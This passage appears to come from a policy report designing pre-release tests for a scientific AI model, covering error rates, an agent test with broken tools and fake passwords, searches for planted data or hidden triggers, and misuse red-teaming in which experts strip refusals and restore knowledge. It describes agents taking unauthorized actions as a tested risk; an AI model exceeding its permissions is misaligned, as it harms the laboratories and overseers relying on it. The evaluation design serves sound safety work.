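| Ordinary error | How often does an honest scientist get a seriously wrong answer? | Specialists grade answers to 1,000 requests drawn at random from laboratory work | At most 10 serious errors | Laboratories that will use the model |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Does the model do much worse outside its training data? | Specialists grade tasks from institutions that contributed no data | Accuracy within 5 points of its score on ordinary work | Laboratories that will use the model |
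| An agent exceeding its limits | What does it do when the work goes wrong? | 300 isolated runs with broken tools, impossible goals and fake passwords, half of them without the execution system | No unauthorized action | Outside evaluator |
| Tampering | Has anyone planted false data or a hidden trigger? | Staff trace each dataset to its source, compare answers with independent measurements and search for triggers | No unexplained source, false answer or trigger | DOE security staff and outside evaluator |
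| Misuse | How much would the model help an attacker? | Experts remove refusals, restore missing knowledge and add search tools, then do the same with the best rival open model | Help below a fixed limit, and no serious help that the rival cannot give | Outside evaluator, with power to delay release |
| Misuse, if experts disagree | Does the altered model help people succeed? | Controlled trial on a safe substitute task | Upper end of the 95% interval for uplift below a fixed limit | Outside evaluator, with power to delay release |

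Ten serious errors in 1,000 requests give a 95% upper limit of about 1.7% on the error rate. That may be acceptable for a research assistant whose work people check, but not for a system that controls equipment. In the agent test, zero unauthorized actions in 300 runs gives an upper limit of about 1% under the tested conditions. A 1% rate could still mean many unauthorized actions in a laboratory with thousands of agents, so the execution system would need strict limits even if the model passed the test.

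The misuse test has a fixed limit as well as a comparison with a rival because comparisons alone would let risk rise gradually. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the one before, that chance would end up 63% higher than at the start.

### What the tests can share

All the tests can use the same computers and software for running the model and recording its answers. A chemist who grades ordinary answers can also judge whether a dangerous answer would work, if they have the necessary clearance. Some questions can be used in more than one test. For example, a question about a compound's stability measures accuracy in the first test and helps show what an attacker could learn in the misuse test. The agent and misuse teams can share isolated machines and methods for getting past safeguards.

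The error test and the misuse test need separate samples and separate versions of the model, because the first uses typical requests to the ordinary model and the second uses a deliberate search with an altered one.

No one who helps train or repair the model should see the hidden test questions. Contributors who supplied a workbench should not grade the model on it. The team that publishes accuracy results for other scientists to reproduce should not handle the model's dangerous answers, which must stay secret.

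### When a model passes one set and fails the other

Suppose the imaginary model passes the error test, with six serious errors in 1,000 requests, but the altered version gives the red team useful help with a toxic compound and the rival model cannot provide the same help. The developer should not publish the weights, however good the accuracy results are. It could still offer the original model to vetted scientists through the Genesis platform, after testing the safeguards there.

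The developer might instead remove the relevant data and retrain the model. Suppose the new version passes the misuse test but now fails the error test, with 14 serious errors, nine of them about storing chemicals and disposing of waste, because the removed data also helped honest chemists. DOE could approve this version for other work and publish it with a clear warning about chemical safety. Some users would ignore the warning, so DOE would have to compare that risk with the benefits of release. Chemists who need reliable answers could use the fuller version on the platform.

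A model might also make 40 serious errors while the red team finds nothing useful to an attacker. It may have passed the misuse test only because it knows too little to be much help, which may also be true of Oak Ridge's FORGE. Publishing the weights would let outsiders improve the model's accuracy, but making it better at chemistry could also make it more useful for building a weapon. Before release, the red team should therefore improve the model as far as a well-equipped outsider could, then repeat the misuse test.
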